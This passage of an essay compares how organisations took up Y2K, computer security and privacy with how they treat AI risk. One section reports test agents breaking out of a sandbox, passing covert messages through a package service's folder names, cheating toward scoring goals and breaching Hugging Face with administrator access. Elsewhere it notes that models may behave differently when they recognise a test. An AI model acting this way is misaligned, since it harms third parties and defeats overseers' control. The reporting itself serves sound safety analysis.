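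How people presented the problem mattered even after it was well known. The National Research Council's *Strategic Management of Information and Communication Technology* (2007), a case study of the US Air Force, reports that resources were hard to get while people saw the problem as an "IT issue". Staff later presented it as a threat to the Air Force's missions, and a temporary office led by a general who was also a pilot took charge. Companies had similar trouble. In April 1997, Gihyo's column *Pacific Connection* quoted a consultant who called the repair a significant, unplanned expense that had "no sponsor".

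Less accurate warnings were sometimes more effective. Thomas concedes that people exaggerated the threat, partly to sell equipment and services and partly because they thought no one would act otherwise.

### Five features that helped

Everyone knew the date, and no executive could postpone it. The deadline had little effect at first, and de Jager's manager used it as a reason to wait. It began to matter when the time left was not much longer than the repairs would take. The New York Stock Exchange, which finished early, had needed seven years and $30 million. The deadline also protected the work from interference. Paul Ingevaldson of the retailer Ace Hardware told Columbia Engineering that IT staff could for once work without users constantly asking for changes. But some companies that chose to replace their systems ran short of time and cut back on testing, which led to failures later.

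Nobody disputed the cause of the Year 2000 problem. Anyone could work out that a program storing years as two digits would get the wrong answer when it subtracted 95 from 00, whereas scientists argued for two decades over whether bisphenol A harmed people at low doses. People disagreed about the consequences. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer and prominent sceptic, pointed out that plenty of computers already reported the wrong date and that nothing serious had happened.

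Companies could check their own systems for the problem by setting the clocks forward. In mid-1997 Chrysler shut down an assembly plant in Michigan and set its clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system let nobody in or out, and the time clocks stopped working. When a Swedish nuclear utility tried the same thing in 1998, its reactor's computers shut the reactor down. These tests convinced people more than articles had. Chrysler also gave up production to run its test, which is evidence of the fifth level of recognition, where a risk changes what a company does. But the Air Force eventually accepted that it couldn't test everything before the deadline, and put more effort into plans for working around failures.

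The repair was huge but finite. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms, but staff could list them and work through the list. Estimates in 1996 put the cost at $1 to $2 per line of code, and automated tools later cut it to a few cents. American accounting rules required companies to charge the cost of modifying software against profits immediately, but finance directors knew that the charge would end.

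Finally, the losses would mostly fall on the firm that neglected the repair, or on business partners who could put pressure on it. This mattered because a fault that hurt outsiders could go unnoticed for much longer than an error in, say, a bank's own loan records. From January 2000, a computer system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Some women at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. The hospitals found the fault only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

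All five features were present at once, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed. The case does suggest that they weren't enough to get company boards to consider the problem. De Jager's manager could have known the date and checked the cause in the 1970s, and the losses would have fallen on the same kinds of companies. The features made the risk easy to act on once auditors, customers and regulators had forced executives to consider it.

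### Whether the spending was needed

Estimates of the worldwide cost range from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas warns that the evidence for them is poor. When 2000 began without a disaster, many people concluded that consultants had invented the problem. The best evidence for this view is that countries that spent much less also avoided catastrophe. According to figures that Thomas quotes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, the United States spent about $34 billion in 1999, Italy $2.5 billion and Venezuela $100 million. Spending per telephone line, which roughly adjusts for the number of digital systems in each country, was $195 in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela.

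Thomas replies that the countries that started late benefited from everyone else's work. Suppliers had already corrected software that they sold worldwide, and early starters had paid for developing the automated tools. Countries that depended less on computers also had less to repair. Engineers had found thousands of real errors, which counters the charge that the problem was invented. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired, and the US Coast Guard found faults that would have disabled ships' steering. Other faults remained and caused problems in January 2000, including 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns and a pumping station stoppage that cut off oil supplies to Istanbul.

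Thomas earned his living from this work, so his judgement that it was worthwhile deserves somewhat less weight. His reply still defeats the simple comparison between countries, because Italy and Venezuela used products that other people had repaired and so don't show what happens without repairs. But the reply justifies only some of the spending. If late starters got much the same result more cheaply, many early starters could presumably have waited to repair their less important systems, or fixed them after they failed. The errors Thomas lists show that it was right to look for faults, but not whether $100 billion would have found nearly all of them.

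Koskinen's defence is weaker. *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke* (Uenuma, 2019) quotes his argument that companies don't spend $100 billion, the estimated American total, on a problem they don't think is serious. The spending shows that companies believed the problem was serious, but they were also under pressure from auditors and lawyers, who would have shared the blame for a failure but didn't have to pay for the repairs.

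Some test results were also less alarming than they sounded. Prospect's *The year 2000 bomb* reported that a consultancy had tested 4,000 popular software packages and found that 64.2 per cent could produce "non-compliant results". That category included both programs that would not run after 1999 and programs that made occasional mistakes.

The food company Kraft's results show why it is hard to settle whether the testing was worthwhile. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and 4 per cent of those, or about three, had a fault. Nobody knew beforehand which three were faulty, so the other 829 or so tests can be called wasted only in hindsight. Kraft also had to stop a production process if its controller failed, because it could not sell food that might be undercooked.

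### Why successful prevention looks like a false alarm

People would have expected a quiet New Year whether the problem had been trivial or had been serious but successfully repaired. Uenuma notes that doomsayers and naysayers could therefore both claim to have been right.

A calculation with invented figures shows how little the quiet night proved. Suppose that someone had thought it equally likely that the fault was grave or trivial. Suppose also that a quiet New Year was certain if it was trivial, and 90 per cent likely if it was grave but companies had done the repairs. After a quiet New Year, the probability that the fault had been grave is

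0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

This is barely below the original 50 per cent. If nobody had made repairs, and the chance of a quiet night despite a grave fault were only 5 per cent, the same calculation would put the chance that the fault was grave at about 5 per cent. A quiet night would then have been strong evidence of a false alarm. People who called the problem a hoax were reasoning as though nobody had done the repairs.

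Better evidence comes from what happened before the repairs, such as the Chrysler test, and from the faults that engineers missed. The National Research Council found surprisingly little analysis of the problem after 1 January 2000 and thought that its reputation as a "nonevent or a hoax" had put researchers off. Companies also drew little attention to the work. One programmer received lunch and a pen for a five-year project, and a former IT director at a grocery chain told Uenuma that executives hadn't wanted to publicise their preparations in case the cash registers failed anyway.

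Managers who remember the Year 2000 problem as an expensive false alarm will be harder to persuade when the next warning comes, and the programmers who could correct them have little evidence except systems that kept working. Exaggerated warnings make this worse, because a prediction of collapse looks especially foolish after an uneventful New Year.

### Which features catastrophic AI risk shares

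Catastrophic AI risk has no fixed date. People forecast when AI systems will gain particular abilities, but the forecasts differ and change, so an executive who wants to wait can pick a late one. A law can set a deadline for publishing a safety plan or filing a report, but a company can meet that deadline without becoming any safer.

Agreement on the cause varies with the kind of harm. Nobody seriously disputes that an AI system could help an attacker break into a company's network, but experts disagree about whether, and how, a model might escape human control on a scale that kills millions of people. In Hilgartner's terms, the causal link for this second harm can still be challenged, as it could be for bisphenol A.

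Companies can test for some of the dangers. A developer can ask a model for help with a weapon and see what it provides, and a deployer can check whether an AI agent can reach the payroll. But neither has a test equivalent to setting a computer's clock forward. Chrysler's computers treated the test date as the real one, whereas an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than it was for Chrysler's computers.

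AI safety work has no natural end either, because developers keep releasing new models and each one needs testing. A finance director could approve a large Year 2000 budget knowing that it would stop in 2000, but has to treat AI safety as a permanent cost. There will also be no date when everyone can agree that the danger has passed, so precautions that work may look unnecessary every year.

If an AI agent corrupts a deployer's accounts, the deployer suffers and will want to prevent it. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, nearly all the harm falls on strangers, as it did with the hospital software. Failures that hurt the deployer also tend to have an agreed cause and a workable test. Companies will therefore probably act first on AI failures that damage their own systems, even if those are the least catastrophic.

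## When incidents change priorities: computer security

Companies took up the Year 2000 problem before it had done much damage, but most waited for damage before taking up computer security. Specialists had described the danger by 1970, but companies mostly left it to technical staff until a series of break-ins over three decades led to executives responsible for security, laws that addressed it and, finally, a separate section on it in annual reports.

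### What makes an event focus attention

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that draws decision-makers' attention to a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon used the term in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), and Thomas Birkland defined it more strictly in *After Disaster* (1997). Birkland's "potential focusing event" is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and affects a particular place or group. Policymakers learn of it at almost the same time as the public. Without the word "potential", people could reason circularly, calling whatever came before a reform a focusing event and ignoring the disasters that changed nothing.

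Birkland compared several kinds of disaster. The US Congress had argued for over a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later, drawing largely on proposals that already existed. Seismologists and engineers used each earthquake to press for better building and more research. No comparable group pressed for change after hurricanes, and Congress mostly talked about relief money. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, supporters and opponents of nuclear power disagreed about what it had shown, because the reactor had partly melted but few people had been measurably harmed.

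These cases suggest three conditions for lasting change: the harm is visible, people accept an explanation of its cause, and an organised group has a remedy ready. Neither Kingdon nor Birkland puts these conditions in quite this form.

Both men were studying governments, but a company's directors often learn of a break-in long before the public does and may be able to keep it quiet. In computer security, this secrecy turned out to be the biggest obstacle to incidents changing corporate priorities.

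### From the Pentagon to a response team

In the 1970s computer security was mainly a military specialism. A task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation told the US Defense Department in 1970 that existing technology could not protect secret files on a computer open to untrusted users. The department's 1983 evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, graded systems largely on how well they kept secrets. David Clark and David Wilson argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) that this emphasis suited businesses badly, because companies worried more about clerks altering the ledger, through fraud or error, than about clerks reading it.

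On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It got in by exploiting flaws in common programs for handling mail and looking up users, and by guessing passwords. Each copy checked whether a machine already had one, but Morris had programmed it to install itself one time in seven regardless, so that nobody could keep it out by faking the answer. Copies accumulated until machines stopped working. The usual estimate is 6,000 infected computers, about a tenth of the internet, though the figure began as a guess.

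The worm's harm was obvious within hours. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT took its code apart within days, so nobody disputed the cause. They also learned how hard it was to help each other, because many sites had disconnected from the network that would have carried the fix. Within weeks the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, funded a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports of flaws and issue warnings.

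Companies now had a place to report attacks and get advice. But the worm did little to interest their directors in computer security. Most of its victims were universities and laboratories, and it destroyed no files.

### Citicorp appoints an executive

In 1994 Vladimir Levin, working from St Petersburg, broke into Citibank's cash management system and ordered transfers of about $10 million from corporate customers' accounts. The bank recovered all but about $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of its size. The theft became public in 1995, and that year the bank's parent company, Citicorp, hired Steve Katz from J.P. Morgan. Katz was by most accounts the world's first chief information security officer.

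The loss was too small to explain the appointment. Citicorp moved money for large corporations that could switch banks, and Katz later said that part of his job was visiting important customers to reassure them. Banks also already employed people who knew the work, so Citicorp could hire someone with experience as soon as it wanted to.

The appointment took computer security to the second level of recognition at one company. Other industries followed slowly, and the retailer Target still had no such officer in 2013.

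### A law that made breaches public

Morris's worm was impossible to hide, and the Citibank theft led to a criminal case, but a company that lost its customers' data in the 1990s could usually keep quiet about it. In April 2002 an intruder got into a State of California data centre that held payroll records for about 265,000 state employees, including legislators, and the state took weeks to tell the employees.

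The legislature passed a notification law the same year, and it took effect in July 2003. Any business or state agency had to tell Californians if an unauthorised person had probably acquired their unencrypted personal information, meaning a name together with something like a social security number or a bank account number and its password. The law exempted encrypted data, so encryption gave companies a specific, fairly cheap way to avoid having to notify people.

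In 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had bought personal records from it. It first notified only Californians, as California law required, then notified more than 100,000 other people after officials elsewhere asked about their own residents. By 2018, all fifty states had notification laws.

After California's disclosure law, even small breaches that companies would once have kept private led to letters to customers and newspaper stories. But Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) that state disclosure laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by only about 6 per cent on average.

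### Target

In November 2013 attackers used a refrigeration contractor's login to enter Target's network, then put software on its tills that copied card details as shoppers paid. They took the details of about 40 million cards and contact information for up to 70 million people. Target had passed an audit against the card industry's security standard that September. It had also installed new detection software. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2014 that the software had raised alerts and that security staff in India had passed them to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on them in time.

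Target's profit for the quarter fell by almost half. Its chief information officer resigned in March 2014 and its chief executive, Gregg Steinhafel, left in May. In June the company hired its first chief information security officer. ISS, an influential adviser to shareholders, recommended voting against seven of the ten directors, but all of them kept their seats.

Steinhafel's departure frightened other executives because he had apparently lost his job over a break-in. The break-in wasn't the only reason, since Target was also losing heavily on its expansion into Canada. But directors of other companies did not need to know how much each had contributed to see that a chief executive could now lose the job after an attack on the tills, so till security became a subject for the board.

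### The SEC's rule and its critics

The SEC issued guidance on disclosing computer security risks in 2011 and 2018, as the law firm Constangy notes. It adopted binding rules in July 2023. Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) explains that a listed company must report a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company can't unreasonably delay that decision, and the rules include a narrow exception for national security and public safety. Item 106 separately requires companies to describe in their annual reports how they identify and manage security risks and who oversees the work, including the board.

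The four-day deadline starts when the company itself judges an incident to be material, which leaves room for discretion. By May 2026 only 29 companies had filed a mandatory report, about one a month, while 50 had filed voluntary ones, according to a count by the law firm Debevoise that ComplianceHub cites, though other counts differ. The gap exists partly because SEC staff asked companies in 2024 to use the mandatory form only for incidents they had found to be material.

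The rule still appears to be in force in December 2026, but support for it has weakened somewhat. In November 2025 the SEC dropped its case against the software company SolarWinds and its security chief over their statements about security. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* reports that lawyers expect less aggressive enforcement under the current chair, Paul Atkins. *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (Atkins, January 2026) invited proposals for revising all of Regulation S-K, which includes Item 106.

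Five banking and securities associations replied in April, asking the SEC to rescind both parts of the rule or narrow them sharply, as freewritings.law describes. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) requested the same relief for foreign companies listed in the United States. Their main complaint about Item 106 is that it gives one risk outsized weight by imposing a kind of detailed disclosure requirement that no other risk has. The complaint is good evidence that computer security has become a much higher priority since 1988, whether or not it justifies repeal. The SEC's first large proposal from the review, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), came in November and does not list Item 106 among the items it would change.

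### Whether share prices would have been enough

Investors might have pushed companies into better security without any of these laws, if breaches cost shareholders enough. Economists test this with event studies. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, and subtract that from what the shares did around the day of the announcement:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

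Here β is the share's usual sensitivity to the market and α is its usual drift. Suppose a share with a β of 1.2 and an α of zero falls by 0.4 per cent on a day when the market rises by 0.5 per cent. Its expected return was 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 per cent, so its abnormal return is −0.4 − 0.6 = −1 per cent.

Early studies found sizeable stock-market losses after security breaches. Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003), in *The economic cost of publicly announced information security breaches*, examined 43 breaches and found that share prices fell by about 5 per cent when outsiders had reached confidential data, with no clear effect otherwise. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004), in *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value*, found that firms lost an average of 2.1 per cent of their market value within two days of the announcement.

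Later estimates are smaller. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found a fall of about 0.6 per cent. *Much Ado about Nothing* (Richardson, Smith and Watson, 2019) covered 827 breaches and found an average loss below 0.3 per cent. The type of data still matters, though. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found a loss of roughly 1 per cent when attackers took customers' financial information, and little effect when they did not.

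The decline may reflect how researchers found their cases. Before 2003, samples included only breaches newsworthy enough to leak, but notification laws later added hundreds of less newsworthy ones. Investors may also have come to expect breaches, in which case share prices already reflect the risk and move less when a breach is announced.

A rough calculation shows how much security spending a 1 per cent loss would justify. If a company valued at £5 billion has a one-in-twenty chance each year of a serious breach, and a breach would cost its shareholders 1 per cent of that value, or £50 million, the expected loss is £2.5 million a year. A security programme that halved the chance of a breach would be worth £1.25 million a year to them, enough to pay for a small team. With the 0.3 per cent figure, the programme would be worth £375,000 a year, which might pay for two or three people.

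Averages hide rare disasters such as the one at Equifax, a credit agency whose shares fell by about a third in little more than a week in September 2017, after it disclosed a breach affecting more than 140 million people. A cautious board might pay well above the expected loss to insure against such a disaster. But the stock market would probably not have raised the priority of security very far on its own. Share prices, like risk registers, don't reflect most of the harm to customers, and investors can't react to a breach they never hear about. Much of the evidence on share prices exists only because legislators had forced companies to disclose breaches. At Citicorp, the better example of market pressure, the pressure came from customers who could leave.

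### What people learn from a near miss

Many break-ins do no lasting harm, and managers may not treat these as warnings. In one experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission who had launched without resolving doubts about the design. Some participants read that the mission had gone well, some that it had failed, and some that a fault had appeared but the spacecraft could carry on because of the angle at which it happened to be facing the sun. The manager's decisions were identical in every version, but participants who read about the lucky escape rated the manager much as those who read about the success did.

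In another experiment, participants controlled a Mars rover as a dust storm approached. They could stop and wait, or drive on and risk wrecking the wheels. Everyone received the same odds of damage, but those who also learned that rovers had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on. Dillon and Tinsley argue that the near misses didn't change people's estimate of the odds but made the same odds feel less dangerous.

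Taking more risk after a near miss isn't always a mistake, because surviving a danger repeatedly can be a good reason to think it smaller than feared. Taking more risk was harder to defend here, because the experimenters had supplied the odds. Managers are seldom told the odds, and in real organisations it is difficult to separate sensible learning from complacency.

The effect also depends on how people describe the event. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes near misses described as disasters that did not happen from those described as disasters that almost happened. People who heard that a house had come through past hurricanes undamaged were less inclined to insure it. When the account made clear that the house had nearly been damaged, they were no less inclined to insure it, or were more inclined.

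### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent has to attack a piece of software through a known weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI ran the agents with reduced safeguards, on virtual computers that were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other.

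Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks discovered that they could leave each other messages by writing them as folder names in Artifactory, the internal service that supplied them with software packages. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board. It found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to the others.

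OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supplies most of the dates:

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | Heavy traffic from agents knocks out Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases an earlier message board, and restarts the tests. Agents set up a new board. |
| 10 | An agent shares 14 Hugging Face credentials that it found exposed on the internet. |
| 11 and 12 | Agents exploit unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers. |
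| 13 to 19 | Agents gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered a breach. |
| 19 to 21 | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents. It traces the breach to them and says so publicly. |

The agents gained nothing by it. They had worked out how to compute the flags within hours, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

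METR and OpenAI differ slightly on why the agents attacked. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their trying to find solutions, though it also describes them as preoccupied with the scoring. METR had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, so many that it delegated much of the reading to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable". It took no payment. It concedes that it chose some of the report's wording partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

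OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", meaning an event that does limited harm but reveals a much larger danger. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, also called it a warning shot on the blog Planned Obsolescence and added that it might be the last.

The harm was visible, with a named victim and a culprit that admitted responsibility, but it was small. ITPro reported that the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials, and OpenAI said its own customers' data was not affected. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to press for a quick release of the company's latest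 model. California has since sued OpenAI over the breach.

People agree on the sequence of events but less on the cause. OpenAI partly blames the models, saying that training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, and that agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks and adopted goals from one another. It also admits that it ran these tests without the monitoring it used elsewhere, which would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* calls that lack of monitoring the greater concern. Recorded Future sells security services, so this view suits its business, but OpenAI's admission supports it.

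The remedy depends on what people decide caused the incident. If they blame poor monitoring, companies can buy more monitoring and the security department can handle the incident as an ordinary matter, much as in Nadella's proposal to treat models as insider risks. If they blame what training does to models, better monitoring gives the developer more time, but it may have to slow down until it can train them differently.

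The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the worst to investigation, ideally by independent researchers, but METR has no power to require this. In computer security, an agency with money created the response team within weeks of the Morris worm, and California's legislature could compel companies to write to their customers. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail.

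The incident did change decisions inside OpenAI. The company says it paused a type of training on the models it intended to release, moved staff to security and safety, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run of that type, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". If this is accurate, the risk reached the fifth level of recognition, at least for a time. OpenAI is the only source for these claims, and it can restart the training when it chooses.

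In late May, weeks before the attack, staff saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. In early July, agents overloaded Artifactory, and OpenAI repaired it and carried on. This seems to fit Dillon and Tinsley's account of complacency after near misses, but complacency may not be the main explanation. The leaders who handled the July outage apparently had not been told about the message board, so they could not have drawn the wrong lesson from it. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who must be told about such signs and who can stop a run.

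For everybody else, the whole incident is a near miss. Executives who read that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion may conclude that ordinary defences work. They would probably take the incident more seriously if they read that the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers and that OpenAI had not noticed.

### What executives reported in September 2026

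IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reports that four in five executives said an AI incident had reached their board or senior executives in the past year. The survey counted agent failures, exposed data, bad decisions by AI systems and security breaches as incidents. Of the organisations where an incident reached that level, 40 per cent changed their AI governance policy or framework in response, or about 32 per cent of the whole sample (0.8 × 0.4).

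Almost all the executives, 98 per cent, said that someone at board level had formal responsibility for AI risk, but their answers varied widely on which post was responsible for harm done by AI agents. The most common answer, the chief information or technology officer, got only 17 per cent. Just 37 per cent had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of what gaps in their AI governance could cost. When the business wanted to deploy AI before its controls were ready, 56 per cent went ahead within agreed limits. The 33 per cent that waited came closest to letting the risk constrain a decision.

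The survey covered 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*). Nordqvist notes that the answers are self-reported, that IBM sells AI and consulting, and that a company may have fixed its software or retrained its staff without changing its policy. The 40 per cent figure could therefore understate companies' response to incidents, though it could also overstate it, since a new paragraph in a policy document counts as a change.

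The 80 per cent is hard to interpret too. "Senior executives" includes the chief information officer, who would hear about most computer failures anyway. A chatbot that quoted a wrong price could also count alongside a serious breach. A single survey, taken two months after OpenAI's disclosure, can't show whether the break-in at Hugging Face changed anybody's mind.

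## Who owns the risk: the rise of privacy officers

The executives in IBM's survey disagreed widely about which role was responsible for harm done by AI agents. In the early 1990s, American companies were just as unsure who was responsible for privacy. Twenty years later, many had a chief privacy officer with staff, a budget and access to the board, although Congress had passed no general privacy law.

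### Privacy without an owner

H. Jeff Smith, a management scholar, studied how seven American companies handled personal information and published the results as *Managing Privacy* in 1994. Executives paid little attention to the subject and left it to middle managers who had no expertise in it. One of these managers admitted that "we don't usually know the right answer, we just try something". The companies had no policy in several important areas, and staff often ignored the policies that did exist.

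Smith found that privacy policy drifted until an outside threat, such as bad publicity or a proposed law, prompted executives to write formal rules. Smith blamed ambiguous American law, which left companies unsure what they had to do and free to do nothing. Managers also tended to think that privacy got in the way of business. Smith proposed a remedy closer to the European approach, with common principles and a government data protection board, according to *Privacy in Europe* by the Berkeley professors Bamberger and Mulligan (2013).

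### How an occupation takes over a problem

The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that occupations compete for professional jurisdiction, an accepted claim to handle a certain kind of problem. In the nineteenth century, for example, unhappy Americans often took their troubles to a clergyman, but psychiatrists later took over much of that work. An occupation has to press its claim in the workplace, with the public and in law. It also needs work that takes judgement, because cheaper staff can do the job if a checklist is enough to get from the diagnosis to the treatment.

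Abbott's theory helps explain which occupation gets a problem, but not why hundreds of companies then create the same post. In "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organisations in the same field alike. One is coercion, by governments or customers too important to refuse. Another is imitation, when managers who don't know what to do copy a company that seems successful. The third comes from professional norms, because people who took the same courses and joined the same associations bring the same ideas to every employer.

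These pressures operate whether or not the arrangement works. A company may appoint a privacy officer because its rivals have one, even if the appointment doesn't make its customers' data safer. The theory can explain almost any resemblance between companies after the fact, because at least one of the pressures is nearly always present.

### What the privacy officers said

The next study of this kind, Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), reported interviews with American chief privacy officers, from nine companies according to Mondaq's *Minding the Gap*. The researchers asked scholars, lawyers, regulators, campaigners and journalists to name the leaders in the field, then interviewed each leader for about two hours. Nearly all of these leaders worked for large companies.

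The officers regarded the law as a minimum. One said it "will only get you so far". All talked about meeting customers' expectations, and some equated privacy with trust.

The privacy officers attributed much of their influence to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and in the mid-1990s it began to consider how that power applied to personal data. It held workshops and issued guidance, then brought cases against companies that had broken their own privacy promises. Later it also pursued companies whose small print technically disclosed what they were doing. Companies could not be sure which practices the FTC would call unfair next. State breach-notification laws added to the pressure.

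Statutes did not tell executives what good privacy practice required, so they deferred to a privacy officer who spent about half the working week with regulators, campaigners and privacy officers at other companies. One officer's bosses asked for a wonderful privacy programme and said "you tell us what that means". Privacy officers had an unusually secure jurisdiction, Abbott's term for a profession's control over an area of work, because the job required judgement that few others in the company claimed to have.

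All three of DiMaggio and Powell's pressures were present. The FTC applied coercive pressure. Companies could also imitate each other at little cost. An officer who had no hope of getting $500,000 for research could borrow methods from companies such as Microsoft, whose privacy staff shared them because companies didn't compete over privacy. The International Association of Privacy Professionals spread common norms through training and certificates. It had more than 12,000 members by 2013 and claimed 25,000 by 2015. Privacy departments grew too. At one company, 20 people worked only on privacy and another 300 handled it within their business units.

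Smith blamed ambiguous law for companies' neglect of privacy, whereas Bamberger and Mulligan think ambiguity helped make privacy officers powerful. Both could be right. In 1994 a company that misjudged an unclear duty risked very little, so it hardly needed an expert. A mistake could do much more damage once the FTC was bringing cases and newspapers were reporting breaches. On this reading, ambiguity strengthened privacy officers only because the FTC was now actively enforcing the law.

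### Vague rules and detailed rules

In *Privacy on the Ground* (2024, first published in 2015), Bamberger and Mulligan extended the comparison to Germany, France, Spain and Britain. They found the strongest privacy management in the United States and Germany, where they considered regulation more ambiguous. French and Spanish companies faced more detailed rules and mostly concentrated on complying with them.

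In France, the regulator CNIL specified what companies had to register and how. One officer complained that CNIL wanted to approve data item by item (last name, first name, gender), while the company wanted to register broad categories. More than half of the French privacy leaders worked on privacy part-time, some for as little as 15 or 20 per cent of their hours.

Spain's regulator could impose large fines, and Spanish privacy officers thought full compliance was impossible. One said that big consumer companies treated the fines "like a tax". Another tracked compliance on a dashboard, where it stood at 82 per cent.

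Abbott's point about checklists fits both countries. The regulator had already done most of the interpreting, so companies needed someone to follow instructions, and they usually gave the job to a lawyer well below board level.

Germany is harder to classify as a country with vague rules. Its data protection law was comprehensive, and any company with at least ten people processing personal data by computer had to appoint a data protection officer. That officer reported directly to top management, and the company had to provide a budget and could not penalise the officer for doing the job. Works councils, which represent employees, could also block systems that monitored staff. These protections might explain the strength of German privacy offices even without ambiguity in the law. Bamberger and Mulligan mean a narrower kind of ambiguity, in which companies had to work out for themselves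 how the statute applied because German regulators mostly gave advice and could not issue binding rules.

The legal duty wasn't enough either. One German officer estimated that more than half of companies had not appointed anyone internally, because regulators rarely checked and the fine was small. The officers said their power had grown only recently, after scandals and a new duty to disclose breaches.

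Britain also complicates the link between ambiguous rules and strong privacy practice. Its regulator had a reputation for broad principles and a light touch, yet British privacy staff held fairly junior posts, as the two researchers told the law professor Daniel Solove in an interview. The comparison covers only five countries, which differ in many ways, so the link is only a plausible hypothesis.

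The choice of interviewees is another weakness, because they were recognised leaders describing their own work and had reason to make it sound important. Bamberger and Mulligan reply that they wanted to find the practices that other companies copy, not to describe the average company. They also checked what the officers told them against organisation charts, internal documents and conversations with engineers.

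This partly answers the charge that they took the officers at their word. But they still compared privacy offices and procedures, not what happened to people's data. A French company with a part-time privacy officer could treat its customers better than an American one with a staff of 20 if French law forbids more. One French officer made a similar point, saying that people in France seldom objected to practices that were legal because the law was already strong. The comparison is good evidence that detailed rules don't automatically produce a strong privacy office, but it doesn't show that vague rules protect people better.

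### Engineers who never met the privacy team

Waldman (2018), in *Designing Without Privacy*, looked for the officers' influence among the people who design software. Waldman, a law professor, interviewed nearly 80 engineers, programmers and designers in 2016 and 2017, as well as 14 lawyers at private firms. The article draws on about 40 of these interviews.

Many of the engineers thought of privacy as giving users notice, or as encryption. Several could not remember meeting anyone from a privacy team. Eleven said privacy had come up only when they joined the company, in one case in a five-minute video. The lawyers who drafted privacy policies were thinking mainly about regulators, and one said the FTC's staff were the only people who read the policies.

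Google had a large privacy team that was supposed to work with product designers. Former employees told Waldman that it mostly reviewed products at the end of the design process, mainly to find out whether anyone could hack them. Both people who had led the team came from computer security. One former employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

Waldman concludes that the privacy officers' idea of privacy had not yet reached many of the people building the products, but doesn't accuse the officers of exaggerating. Waldman also cautions that the sample isn't representative, since many of the interviewees came through other interviewees or conferences.

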